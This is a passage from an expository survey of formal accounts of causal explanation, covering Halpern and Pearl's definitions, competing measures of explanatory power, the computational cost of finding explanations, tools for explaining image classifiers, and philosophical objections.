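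Allowing incomplete descriptions brings back the opposite problem. A description becomes more probable as it leaves out more detail, so the vaguest one always ranks highest. Other researchers therefore restricted which incomplete descriptions could count as explanations. Solomon Shimony, for example, required an explanation to include the variables relevant to the evidence and omit the rest. Chajewska and Halpern doubt that this makes explanations short enough, because each one must still include at least one complete path back to a variable with no causes in the model.

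### Ranking by power and probability together

To compare the two approaches, Chajewska and Halpern describe a bag of 100 coins. Ninety-nine land heads nine times in ten, and one lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it, and gets tails. The probability of tails was 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108.

| Answer | Prior probability | Probability given tails | Ratio Pr⁻(tails given the answer)/Pr⁻(tails) |
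|---|---|---|---|
| The coin favours heads | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| The coin favours tails | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8.33 |

Gärdenfors's measure favours the second answer, although it is very probably false. The most-probable-state approach favours the first, although a coin biased towards heads makes tails *less* likely. Chajewska and Halpern say that this answer may be the correct diagnosis, but that it does not seem right to call it an explanation.

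By Bayes' rule, the ratio multiplied by the prior probability equals the probability given tails. The most-probable-state approach therefore already multiplies power by prior probability, and this always favours the less specific answer. If a sheltered part of a lawn is wet, "it rained and was very windy" accounts for this better than "it rained", but it can never have the higher product.

Chajewska and Halpern propose keeping the two numbers separate. One explanation is at least as good as another if both its ratio and its prior probability are at least as high. If each explanation is higher on one number, neither is better and the user has to choose. Under this ordering, an irrelevant addition makes an answer worse, because it lowers the prior probability without raising the ratio. But the ordering settles only one of the six comparisons between the four answers about Victoria, ranking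 the sunny trip above the salon. It does not even rank "Victoria went to the Canaries" above the salon, because the salon has a slightly higher ratio. Chajewska and Halpern admit that the ordering seems too weak.

Borner is less troubled by the lack of a single ranking because he regards power and probability as separate virtues. He follows Lipton, who distinguished how "lovely" an explanation is from how likely it is. Suppose a window is broken. An alien with a laser gun would be a powerful explanation but a very implausible one. A squirrel throwing a nut is a weak explanation, and it remains weak even if it becomes more probable because the local paper reports that squirrels have been throwing nuts all over town. On this view, the friend's difficulty in choosing an answer is real but isn't a fault in the measures.

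### Borner's objections

Borner objects to how Halpern and Pearl calculate the measures. He proposes replacing goodness with a *degree of explanatory completeness*, which is the probability of K(X = x, φ) without conditioning on X = x. Here K(X = x, φ) follows his own definition of explanation, which requires the hearer to be sure of whatever the answer omits. The completeness of "Victoria went to the Canaries" is therefore the probability that it was sunny there, which is 0.97 given the tan.

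His argument for the change uses a hearer with five equally likely contexts. Victoria went to the Canaries in two of them, and it was sunny both times. In the three contexts where she stayed at home, it was sunny in the Canaries only once. The trip has a goodness of 1, the same as the trip and the sun together, and Borner finds this clearly wrong because the hearer is unsure about the sun. His own measure gives the trip 0.6. (One of his contexts contains no tan, which Halpern and Pearl's definition forbids. Removing it gives 0.75 and does not affect the argument.)

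But this hearer thinks that Victoria always finds sun when she goes to the Canaries. Once he accepts that she went, he can infer the sun, and the weather there while she was at home doesn't affect how well a trip explains her tan. This is the same disagreement as the one about the match and the benzine. Goodness measures how complete the answer is for someone who has drawn its consequences, while Borner's measure reflects how much the answer leaves the hearer to work out.

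Borner's measure can also give one answer several grades. In the dry forest that burned because of either a match or lightning, dryness belongs to two possible causes: "dry and a match" and "dry and lightning". If the hearer gives the match a probability of 0.7 and the lightning 0.3, dryness is 0.7 complete as part of the first explanation and 0.3 complete as part of the second. Borner calls this an *ambivalent* partial explanation.

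Borner's case against the power measure is less successful. In his example, Lena tosses a coin that lands tails nine times in ten, and it lands heads. He calculates that "Lena tossed it" explains the heads with a power of 1, and would still do so if the coin almost always landed heads. He rightly says that tossing a coin biased toward tails is a very weak explanation of heads. But he gets the power of 1 by including the contexts where the coin lands tails in K(X=x, φ), which his own definition of explanation allows but the 2005 definition does not.

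Without those contexts, the toss explains nothing in Borner's model. The coin can land heads only if Lena tosses it, so the hearer already knows that she did. To grade the toss, we have to add another possibility, such as Lena's laying the coin down heads up. The power of the toss is then 0.1 for this coin and 0.99 for one that lands heads 99 times in 100, which is what Borner wanted.

Halpern and Pearl's measure also does fairly well on a test that Borner sets for other measures. He thinks an answer's power should not depend on how likely the answer is, or on how likely other causes are. Suppose a dropped match starts a fire with probability 0.9, and other sources start one with probability 0.08. Chajewska and Halpern's ratio for the match is 1.1 if a match is dropped with probability 0.9, but 5.6 if that probability is 0.1. Halpern and Pearl's power does not change with the probability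 that a match is dropped. It changes with the probability of the other sources only if the model treats them as exogenous. If they are endogenous, we may suppose them absent, so the power of the match is always 0.9. If they are exogenous, the match is not a cause when they would have burned the forest anyway, so its power is 0.83, and it falls to 0.27 if the other sources start a fire with probability 0.7.

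Borner's own measure avoids this dependence by using only the strengths of the causes that an answer cites. It also applies to answers like "because of this, despite that", which Halpern and Pearl's definition does not allow. Suppose that poison kills with probability 0.9 and an antidote works with probability 0.8. "Pete died because an assassin poisoned his tea and his bodyguard gave him no antidote" has a power of 0.9. "Pete died because an assassin poisoned his tea, despite the antidote" has a power of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. For Halpern and Pearl, the antidote is not a cause of death, so minimality removes it from the answer. If the bodyguard gives the antidote half the time, the poison alone has a power of 0.54, the average of the two cases. Borner's measure is more informative here, but to use it we must know the strength of each cause separately.

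### Power as reduced surprise

The philosophers Eva and Stern (2017), in *Causal Explanatory Power*, return to Gärdenfors's idea that a powerful explanation makes the explanandum less surprising, and they use interventions to remove the barometer problem. They start from a measure by Schupbach and Sprenger. If p is the probability of the explanandum and x its probability given the candidate, that measure can be written as

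(x − p) / (x + p − 2xp).

It is 1 when the candidate makes the explanandum certain, 0 when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the explanandum less likely. Schupbach and Sprenger meant it only for candidates that some other theory has already identified as explanations. Eva and Stern want the measure to identify causal explanations too, and they calculate it in three steps:

1. Take the probabilities from the causal model, and ignore what actually happened.
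2. Set every other variable whose value the hearer knows to that value, by intervention.
3. Let x be the probability of the explanandum if an intervention makes the candidate true.

Moving the needle of a barometer does not change the probability of rain, so x = p and the barometer has no power on Eva and Stern's measure. A cause can have positive power on this measure even when it is not correlated with its effect. Suppose that smoking causes lung cancer, but a gene makes people both more likely to smoke and less likely to get lung cancer. The gene's protection could cancel out the harm from smoking, so that smokers get lung cancer no more often than anyone else. Smoking would then not explain a case of cancer under Gärdenfors's definition. It would still have positive power on Eva and Stern's measure, because making someone smoke does not give them the gene.

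The second step uses interventions because ordinary conditioning can create misleading correlations. Suppose three dominoes stand in a row, and a fourth, off to one side, could knock over either the second or the third. We know that the second fell, and we are asking how well the fall of the first explains the fall of the third. The first can affect the third only through the second, so it should add nothing. But if we condition on the second domino's fall, learning that the first fell makes it less likely that the fourth did, since the first already accounts for the second's fall. This changes the probability that the third fell. If we instead set the second domino to "fallen" by intervention, its fall is no longer evidence about what pushed it, and the first domino gets a power of 0.

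For Victoria's trip, x = 0.91 and p = 0.343, so the power on Eva and Stern's measure is 0.90, about the same as on Halpern and Pearl's. The agreement is a coincidence. If Victoria went to the Canaries nine years out of ten, a tan would be unsurprising, and Eva and Stern's measure would drop to 0.35 while Halpern and Pearl's stayed at 0.90. Eva and Stern consider this drop an advantage because people tend to prefer abnormal causes in explanations. Borner considers it a defect because the trip is just as likely to tan her however often she goes.

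Eva and Stern also discuss two very accurate marksmen, either of whom may shoot a victim. They say that if we know the second one shot, the first one's shot becomes a very poor explanation of the death, because the death was almost certain anyway. Their formula gives a different result. Suppose that each marksman shoots half the time and that 99 in 100 of his shots kill. The power of the first marksman's shot is 0.97 if we know nothing about the second, and still 0.96 if we know that the second shot too. It stays high because the first shot removes nearly all of the small doubt that remained. The difference x − p, which falls from 0.25 to 0.005, matches their description much better.

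If the second marksman never misses, x and p are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. Borner points out that this is a version of the problem Eva and Stern hoped to solve, which is that nothing can raise the probability of an explanandum that is already certain. They avoid it when the hearer knows only that the victim died, but not when she also knows of another cause strong enough to guarantee the death.

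Borner's other objection is that a real cause can make its effect less likely. Suppose that a poor marksman shoots and kills the victim, and that a better one would have shot if he had not. His shot lowered the victim's chance of dying, so Eva and Stern's measure gives it negative power. This contradicts their claim that something causally explains an event exactly when its power is positive. Halpern and Pearl first determine in which contexts the shot was a cause, then how probable those contexts are, so the poor marksman's shot keeps a positive power. However, their measure does not show whether his shot made the death more or less likely.

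*Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power* (2023) tries to combine both ideas. It assumes that, other things being equal, an explanation is more powerful the more of the effect's causal history it cites and the better it lets us predict the effect, and it proves that only one family of functions satisfies both conditions. But a fuller causal history is a longer conjunction and therefore less probable, so the friend still has to choose between likely and powerful answers, as in Halpern and Pearl's account.

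## Finding explanations by computer: the cost and the use on image classifiers

To grade Victoria's trip as an explanation of her tan, we had to decide in each context whether the trip caused the tan. That example had three unknowns and five contexts. Halpern and Pearl hoped that programs would find explanations, but programs have to handle much larger models, where the number of things to check soon becomes unmanageable.

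### Counting the checks

In the story of Suzy, Billy and the bottle, if the hearer does not know which of the children threw, K has four contexts. Apart from the bottle, the model has four variables: whether each child throws and whether each rock hits. An intervention can leave each of the four alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 3⁴ = 81 interventions in each context, counting the one that changes nothing. A program that tries them all in all four contexts solves the equations 324 times. It can then look up everything that the 2016 conditions require for the candidate explanation and every smaller part of it, including which changes would save the bottle while other variables keep their actual values.

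Suzy's throw meets the conditions for an explanation, as Chockler and Halpern also find for the same K. Billy's throw is also sufficient, but it is not part of a cause when both children throw.

The table of results triples in size with each added yes/no variable and doubles with each added yes/no unknown in the context. With twenty of each, it has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ entries.

The 2005 definition of cause uses the same results but combines them in more ways. To test Suzy's throw in one context under the modified definition, a program either leaves each of three variables alone or holds it at its actual value, which gives 2³ = 8 choices. Under the 2005 definition, each variable may also be set to a new value, so there are 3³ = 27 choices. For each choice that saves the bottle, the program must look up eight more results to check that the bottle still breaks if Suzy throws and only some of the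 changes are made.

### How hard the problem is in general

A well-designed program could skip many of these checks. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2003), in *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, worked out how hard the problem remains in the worst case. Their results are for the original definition of explanation, which sets the same conditions as the 2005 version but uses the more permissive 2001 definition of cause.

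They place each problem in a complexity class, a family of problems of similar difficulty. The best known is NP, which contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, although finding the proof may take very long. For example, "hold Billy's hit at 0" is a short proof that the bottle's breaking depended on Suzy's throw. Harder classes have longer chains of "there is" and "for every":

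- Σ₂ contains problems of the form "there is an *a* such that for every *b*...", and Σ₃ adds another "there is".
- Π₂, Π₃ and Π₄ have chains of two, three and four links that start with "for every".
- D combines an NP question with one where every "no" has a short proof. D₂ combines a Σ₂ question with a Π₂ question.

Each problem in the table is as hard as any in its class.

| Question | Any variables | Yes/no variables only |
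|---|---|---|
| Is the candidate a cause in one context (idle conjuncts allowed)? | Σ₂ | NP |
| Is it an explanation? | D₂ | D |
| Is it a partial explanation? | quick, given one batch of answers to Σ₂ questions | quick, given one batch of answers to NP questions |
| Do the given variables supply any explanation? | Σ₃ | Σ₂ |
| Is it an explanation, if a rule describes K? | Π₄ | Π₃ |
| Is it an explanation, if the hearer is unsure of the laws? | Π₃ | Π₃ |

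Recognising an explanation is only a little harder than recognising a cause. The cause condition requires a "yes" in each context in K, and minimality requires a "no" for each smaller part of the candidate. For a partial explanation, the program first finds the contexts in which the candidate is a cause. It can check all the contexts at once, and calculating the goodness then takes little extra work.

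Deciding whether any explanation exists is harder, because a program cannot start with a long candidate and trim it. What remains may be something the hearer already knows, as with the arsonist's match and his sneeze.

The difficulty increases most when K is too long to list. If a detective knows only that at least one of thirty suspects was in the forest, that short rule describes more than a billion contexts. To test minimality, the program must show that for every smaller part of the candidate there is a context in K where, for every choice of changes, something goes wrong. Partial explanations become equally hard to recognise. Checking whether one reaches a given goodness is probably harder still, because it requires adding up probabilities over all those contexts.

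If the hearer is unsure of the laws, explanations include causal statements, and checking minimality means comparing the models consistent with those statements. Just deciding whether two models agree on every causal statement is a Π₃ problem, even with yes/no variables, so restricting variables to two values no longer makes the problem easier.

These results don't automatically carry over to the 2016 definition, but we can count its quantifiers in the same way. "Part of an actual cause" means that there is a larger conjunction that is a cause, and that no smaller part of that conjunction is a cause. Checking this is a Σ₂ problem, and the sufficiency condition is quick to check. Recognising a 2016 explanation when K is given as a list is therefore no harder than D₂, the class for the original definition.

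### Models that are easier

The worst case need not arise in practice. In *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, Eiter and Lukasiewicz identify families of models in which a program can check explanations in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. One family consists of trees, where each variable directly affects only one other and all the arrows lead towards the event being explained. Each variable must also have a limited number of values and direct causes.

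In a tree, only one path leads from the candidate to the explanandum, and the program works backwards along it. It starts with the values that would make the explanandum false, then finds which values of the preceding variable on the path would produce them, given some choice of values for the variables that join from the side. It repeats this step until it reaches the candidate. This avoids having to consider all the side variables together, which makes brute force slow.

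A similar method works if the variables fall into layers of limited size and each layer affects only the next. A program can quickly recognise both kinds of model, and can first delete variables that are irrelevant to the candidate's effect.

The model of a forest fire that either lightning or a match could start is a tree. The bottle model is not, because Suzy's hit affects the bottle directly and also by stopping Billy's rock from hitting it. It isn't layered either. This is awkward, since the definition holds variables fixed in order to handle cases like this one. The method extends to any model that splits into a chain of small blocks, but Eiter and Lukasiewicz leave open how to find the blocks efficiently.

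### Pixels as variables

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat". Following earlier work by Mothilal and co-authors, Chockler and Halpern give it a simple causal model. Each pixel is an endogenous variable whose value is its colour and brightness, and the label is another. The label depends on all the pixels, and no pixel affects another. The exogenous variables only fix the pixels, so a context is an image. K is the set of images the hearer considers possible, and the probability of a context is the probability of encountering that image.

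A set of pixels, with their actual colours, is a sufficient cause of the label "cat" in the 2016 sense if every image containing those pixels gets that label, no smaller set will do, and at least one of the pixels is part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that the last condition follows from the others as long as some image gets a different label. A smallest change to the picture that alters its label must affect at least one of the chosen pixels, because otherwise the picture would still contain them all and would still be labelled "cat". The changed pixels together are a but-for cause, so any chosen pixel among them is part of a cause.

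The proof relies on the pixels being independent. Chockler and Halpern imagine two coupled pixels, where turning on the first turns off the second, which reproduces the story of Suzy and Billy. They think real images may contain such connections and that existing tools ignore them. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, reply in effect that covering one part of a picture does not change the other pixels. That seems right if we are explaining what a classifier does with a finished picture, but coupling matters if we are also explaining how the picture came about.

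The shortcut also fails for partial explanations. Chockler and Halpern construct a labelling rule under which one pixel's colour is enough for the label in 90 per cent of images. But when the images have 21 pixels, that colour is part of a cause of the label in only about one in 500,000 of the images that have both the colour and the label. They admit that the example is contrived.

### What Mothilal and co-authors changed

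Mothilal and co-authors say they use Halpern's definition, but Chockler and Halpern find three differences. First, Mothilal and co-authors require some part of the explanation to be an entire actual cause in each context, whereas Halpern requires only that one conjunct be part of a cause. Second, they omit the requirement that the variables held fixed keep their actual values. This matters little because they consider only but-for causes, for which no variables are held fixed. Third, they let K contain every possible image.

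The first change oddly excludes some good explanations. Suppose that any one of three voters can elect a candidate. Under Halpern's definition, each vote explains the victory by itself. If all three vote for her, however, the only actual cause is the three votes together, so Mothilal and co-authors' version allows only the explanation that mentions all three. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. Halpern's definition accepts either set of pixels, while the stricter version accepts only the two together. Anything that meets the stricter conditions is still a partial explanation in Halpern's sense, so the change does not let in bad explanations.

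### Explaining "no tumour"

The third change matters most when a classifier's output is that something is absent, such as "no tumour" for a brain scan. Under the 2016 definition, a set of pixels explains this output if their colours make "no tumour" very probable, and if changing one of them, perhaps along with others, would change the output to "tumour".

But tumours are rare. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, "no tumour" is about 99 per cent probable given almost any single pixel. Such a pixel may also belong to a group of pixels that, if altered, would change the result to "tumour". It then scores well on both conditions but is useless as an explanation.

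Chockler and Halpern solve this by changing K and the probabilities. If we consider only patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and 40 in 100 of them have one, the single pixel's score falls to about 60 per cent. If we also require scores very close to 1, the explanation has to include pixels from all the likely sites. We can also restrict K to images in which the unsuspicious regions are blank, so that the explanation concentrates on the suspicious ones, much as a radiologist would. If we know the smallest size a tumour can be, a "net" of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that also works as an explanation.

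None of this is possible if K must contain every image. But if K can leave some images out, the explanation depends mostly on the choice of K, and the definition gives no rule for choosing it. Chockler and Halpern report no experiments on explaining absence. They say no existing tool can do it, because the tools start by ranking pixels by importance, and a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain.

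### What the tools compute

Chockler and colleagues built a tool called ReX that uses a simpler definition. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gets the original label when all the others are blank. Checking whether a set is enough takes one run of the classifier, but proving that no smaller set would do is hard in the worst case (the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that only the "no" answers have short proofs). ReX therefore looks for a set that is nearly minimal:

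1. It cuts the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier on each combination of them, with the rest blank.
2. It scores each rectangle by how few others it needs to produce the label. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1, and one that needs a partner scores ½.
3. It cuts up the useful rectangles in the same way until the pieces are tiny.
4. It repeats this from 20 random starting points, averages the scores, and adds pixels in order of score until the label returns.

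The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the number of possible sets doubles with each one.

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on four collections of images and three neural networks, and compared it with up to eight other tools. The other tools only rank pixels, so the researchers used the same final step to turn each ranking into an explanation. The table shows the average share of the image that an explanation took up, for images from ImageNet.

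| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 66.9% |
| Vision transformer | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 54.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 43.6% |

ReX took about six seconds per image, against about four for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals. On images with artificial patches over them, 97 per cent of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay outside the patch, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other methods. But on one collection with human-drawn outlines, 62 per cent of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 fell inside the outline, against 67 per cent for Grad-CAM.

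Size is a natural measure here because the definition asks for minimal sets, but it favours a tool designed to find them. The simpler definition also leaves out K. It requires the pixels to be enough for the label when everything else is blank, but they might not be enough if other parts of the picture were visible. This can matter in practice, since the networks were often more confident with part of an image than with the whole. Chockler and colleagues prove that their definition matches Halpern's modified definition of *cause*, in that the blankness of the chosen pixels is an actual cause of a blank image not getting the label. None of their measures involves a viewer, so the experiments do not test whether people learn anything from the pixels.

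The interventions, which blank out parts of an image, also pose a problem. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare networks, notes that virtually every image altered this way is unlike those the network trained on, and that the network may have very low confidence in the label it gives to a sufficient set.

Later work brings back something like the cause condition. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) use "complete" explanations. These are sets of pixels that produce the label by themselves and whose removal from the original image changes the label. They are generally larger than sets that are only sufficient.

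### Searching for causes approximately

Outside image classification, variables affect one another, and a program has to search for actual causes. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents programs that try to list every cause under the modified definition. Earlier solvers handled only yes/no variables and usually returned just the smallest cause.

Finding the smallest cause is not enough for explanations. If Borner's dry forest had both lightning and a match, the smallest cause would be the dryness. The match would be only part of a larger cause, the match and the lightning together, so a program that found only the smallest cause would wrongly report that the match fails the 2016 cause condition.

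Their basic program starts by changing single variables and keeps the few changes that seem closest to undoing the effect. It extends each of these by one more variable, which it either changes or holds at its actual value, and repeats this step. A second program also uses the causal graph and works backwards, much like Eiter and Lukasiewicz's method. It finds the combinations of direct causes that would undo the effect, then replaces those causes by their own direct causes.

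Reyd and colleagues tested both programs on a model of attackers trying to steal a computer's master key. The model has 11 variables for each attacker plus three others, so with ten attackers it has 113 variables, and brute force would need more than 10⁵³ interventions. The second program found every cause in about 0.02 seconds with two attackers and 1.2 seconds with ten. With five attackers and a narrow search, the basic program scored 90 points lower than the second, out of 100, for overlap with the true list of causes.

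This model suits the second program, since each cause involves at most two attackers. Reyd and colleagues also generated 300 random models with five to ten variables. Without shortcuts, both programs found exactly the right causes every time. When the basic program kept only the best 256 options at each step, it got the complete list right in 83 per cent of the models. When it kept only four, it did so in 59 per cent. Extra arrows in the graph only slowed the second program down, but when up to one arrow per variable was missing, it got the list right in only 40 per cent of the models.

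To test an explanation, a program would have to run such a search in every context in K where the candidate and the explanandum are both true. Checking the sufficiency condition adds only one run of the model per context, but search errors accumulate across contexts. If each list of causes has an 83 per cent chance of being complete, K has ten such contexts and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten lists are complete is about 16 per cent. A missing cause matters only if the candidate appears in no other cause in that context, in which case the program rejects a good explanation. If the search wrongly lists a combination with an unnecessary member as a cause, the program may accept a bad explanation.

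## Accounts that reject the conditions

The tools that explain image classifiers leave out the hearer because this makes the search easier. Some philosophers would leave the hearer out on principle, because they hold that an explanation is a fact about the world and does not depend on what anyone knows. Other critics keep the hearer and the causal model, but think Halpern and Pearl were wrong to require every explanation to meet the conditions of cause, minimality and novelty.

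### Explanations as facts in the world

Halpern and Pearl's basic definition does not require an explanation to be true, and Borner points out that it does not require the hearer's causal model to be true either. Someone who is certain that witches ruin harvests, but unsure whether a witch lives nearby, can therefore have an explanation of a bad harvest that meets all the definition's conditions.

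Carl Craver objects to any account that allows this. Borner reports his argument that scientists who explain something commit themselves to describing, as accurately and completely as possible, the structures in the world responsible for it. Craver thinks the standards for a good explanation come from this commitment, so a theory of explanation cannot treat those structures as optional. Michael Strevens calls an explanation "something out in the world, a set of facts to be discovered". He grants that philosophers will sometimes study how scientists communicate, but only as astronomers study the atmosphere's distorting effect, to see the stars more clearly.

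Borner agrees that a *correct* explanation depends on the world. An answer is correct if it is an actual explanation for the hearer, she has no false beliefs, and the causal model describes the world accurately. But he denies that every explanation has to be correct. A doctor weighing three diagnoses has to compare them as explanations before she knows which is true, so she needs *potential* explanations, which only have to fit her beliefs.

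The distinction answers Craver's objection, but Borner's definition of a correct explanation is too strict. He calls an answer an actual explanation only if the hearer is already sure that it names the cause. Suppose a detective thinks that either a match or lightning started a fire, and it was in fact a match. On Borner's definition, "someone dropped a match" becomes a correct explanation for her only after she has ruled out lightning. The optional requirements that Halpern and Pearl suggest work better. If the explanation must be true in the actual context, and K must contain that context, their cause condition guarantees that the match was a cause. The match then explains the fire to the detective even while she is unsure what started it. Craver could still ask only that the model be accurate.

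This does not satisfy someone who, like Strevens, wants an account of explanation that doesn't refer to a hearer at all. Borner considers defining a correct explanation as a strong actual cause in an accurate model, regardless of who is asking. He rejects the idea because studies by Waskan and colleagues (2014) and by Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2020) suggest that both scientists and laypeople think an explanation has to produce understanding in someone. But Craver's claim is about what scientists should aim at, and evidence about how people use the word "explanation" can't settle that.

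A better reason for keeping the hearer in the account is that an event has many causes. The causes of a forest fire may include the match, the oxygen, the dry weather and the planting of the trees, and all of them count equally under a definition of actual cause. An account that leaves out the hearer needs another way to choose among them. The philosopher Angela Potochnik takes a middle position in *Scientific Explanation* (2016), arguing that an explanation must both depict what is responsible for the explanandum and be able to create understanding in its audience.

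### Causal history, what-if questions and relevance

David Lewis ties explanation to causes, but his account lacks most of Halpern and Pearl's other conditions. They consider his view compatible with their definition, but it does not require minimality, because he held that an explanation gets better the more it says about the event's causal history. He would also accept a fact that was a cause in the actual case, even if the hearer can imagine situations in which it was true but not a cause.

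James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock describe explaining as giving the resources to answer questions about how the outcome would have differed under other initial conditions. They would keep causal models and interventions, which can be used to answer such questions, but they would treat the equations as the main part of an explanation. Woodward also values causal relationships that still hold when other conditions change, because they are more useful for controlling things.

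On Woodward and Hitchcock's account, the causal statement in Halpern and Pearl's general definition becomes the main part of the answer, and there is no reason to trim it. Someone asking about a case of paresis should ideally learn the whole model, even where Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition forbids it. Woodward and Hitchcock also drop the novelty condition, because their account does not depend on what the hearer knows.

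Bas van Fraassen kept the dependence on the hearer's circumstances but dropped the requirement that explanations cite causes. For him, an explanation answers a why-question, and the context determines both the alternatives to the explanandum and what sort of fact is relevant. In an example he takes from Norwood Hanson, a physician attributes a death on the road to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen concludes that no single relation links all explanations to what they explain.

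Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied that, with no limits on what may count as relevant, anything can explain anything. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* offers a simpler reading of the crash example, in which all four experts cite parts of one causal model and choose different parts because their audiences have different needs. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, she would be wrong to describe internal injuries.

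Van Fraassen also proposed three ways in which one answer can be better than another: it can be more probable, favour the explanandum more strongly over its alternatives, or make the other answer irrelevant to the explanandum's probability. The third always favours the later event in a causal chain, but Harding and co-authors cite experiments in which people prefer earlier ones. None of his criteria tests for a cause, so they are closer to Gärdenfors's account than to Halpern and Pearl's.

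### What "because" tells the hearer

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard keep the roles of causes and the hearer in Halpern and Pearl's account, but explain the rest by how people talk to each other. They assume that "E because X" means that X was an actual cause of E. A hearer who believes the speaker therefore rules out every setting in which X was not an actual cause of E.

Their first example is a variant of the one about Victoria's tan. Alice comes back to work with a tan, and when Bob asks why, she says she was in Rome. As in Victoria's case, the tan could have come from a sunny trip or a tanning salon. Bob knows this, so he considers five situations possible. The probabilities in the table are the ones her friend had after seeing Victoria's tan.

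| In Rome | Sunny there | Salon | Probability | Compatible with "I was in Rome" | Compatible with "because I was in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.708 | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.079 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.009 | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.184 | no | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.020 | no | no |

The bare fact that Alice was in Rome leaves three situations. "Because I was in Rome" leaves only two, and it was sunny in both, so Bob learns about the weather without Alice mentioning it. (The second row assumes a definition, like the 2005 one, on which either of two sufficient sources is a cause. Under the modified definition, the trip is only part of a cause there.)

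For Halpern and Pearl, Alice's answer is merely a partial explanation, as Victoria's trip was, because of the third row.

The two accounts are closer than this suggests. The answer's goodness of 0.99 on Halpern and Pearl's measure is the probability that "because I was in Rome" is true, for someone who has learned only the bare fact. If Rome were sunny just one day in five, the goodness would fall to 0.71, but Bob could still be certain from "because I was in Rome" that the sun had shone.

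The accounts differ on whether the hearer can rely on the speaker. Halpern and Pearl want the hearer to be able to see that the fact, if true, would be a cause. Harding and co-authors let the speaker vouch for that. If Bob hears about the trip from a colleague who has not seen the tan, he learns only that the trip happened, and Halpern and Pearl's grade describes his position correctly. If he hears about it from Alice, he can take her word that the trip was the cause.

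Halpern and Pearl can't capture this extra information by attaching a causal statement to the fact, because Bob already knows how people get tans. All five rows therefore share one model, and a causal statement can't remove only the third. Attaching one works for the thatched house because the hearer there is unsure of the laws.

### Choosing the most useful answer

A tan or a fire usually has several causes, so a speaker can give several true answers. To rank them, Harding and co-authors use the *rational speech act* framework, in which linguists and psychologists model speakers and hearers as reasoning about each other's choices. They give the hearer a decision problem, which consists of some possible actions and a reward for each action in each setting. The calculation has four steps:

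1. The speaker imagines a literal-minded hearer, who discards the settings in which an answer is false and then takes the action with the highest expected reward.
2. She works out the reward that each possible answer would lead this hearer to in the actual setting, subtracts the cost of saying and understanding the answer, and picks the answer with the best result.
3. The real hearer knows that she chooses in this way. He weights each setting by how likely she would have been to give this answer there, and then acts.
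4. The *goodness* of the answer is the reward he gets in the actual setting minus the reward he would have got without any answer.

The third step lets Bob, when he is late for a meeting, infer from "because you were late" that the forgotten birthday did not matter. The formulas also allow for mistakes by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its value). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the best option, and Harding and co-authors mostly set β to infinity.

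Often the speaker does not know what the hearer wants to do. For these cases, one account defines a *manipulation game*, based on the idea that people want causal information to control things. The hearer names one variable and scores the total probability of the contexts in which some change to that variable would change whether the explanandum is true.

The game accounts for a pattern that psychologists have found repeatedly. People prefer to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both of two causes, and the usual one when either is enough. Suppose a house has a thatched roof with probability 0.2 and suffers a drought with probability 0.8. If a fire needs both, changing the roof changes the outcome whenever there is a drought, so the roof scores 0.8, while the drought scores only 0.2. If either is enough, the scores are reversed. So a speaker who wants to help someone who doesn't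 know the causal structure will mention the roof in the first case and the drought in the second.

If we set aside the novelty condition, Halpern and Pearl's explanatory power gives the same ranking when the fire needs both causes, with 0.8 for the roof and 0.2 for the drought. But when either cause is enough, both have a power of 1.

The game works less well for Alice's trip to Rome. With the probabilities used for Victoria, Bob would score 0.81 by naming the trip, 0.73 by naming the salon and 0.27 by naming the weather. He can work out these scores before Alice says anything, because they depend only on the model, not on what happened this time. Her answer therefore has a goodness of 0 in the manipulation game.

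The answer has value only if Bob wants something that depends on how she got this tan, such as whether to ask her about Rome or about the salon. Even then, it helps him only if he would otherwise have guessed the salon. If he always takes the better bet, he would have asked about Rome anyway. This is a strange result for an ordinary, satisfying explanation, and it suggests that people value being sure of the cause even when it doesn't change what they do.

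### Novelty and minimality as tendencies

On this account, speakers usually avoid telling people what they already know because it is seldom useful. Suppose the neighbour knows that the burnt house had a thatched roof and that there was a drought, but not which of them matters. He is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof and whether to move somewhere wetter. If he has already learned that the drought was a cause, hearing it again changes neither decision, but hearing that the thatch was also a cause may lead him to replace his roof. A helpful speaker will therefore mention the thatch.

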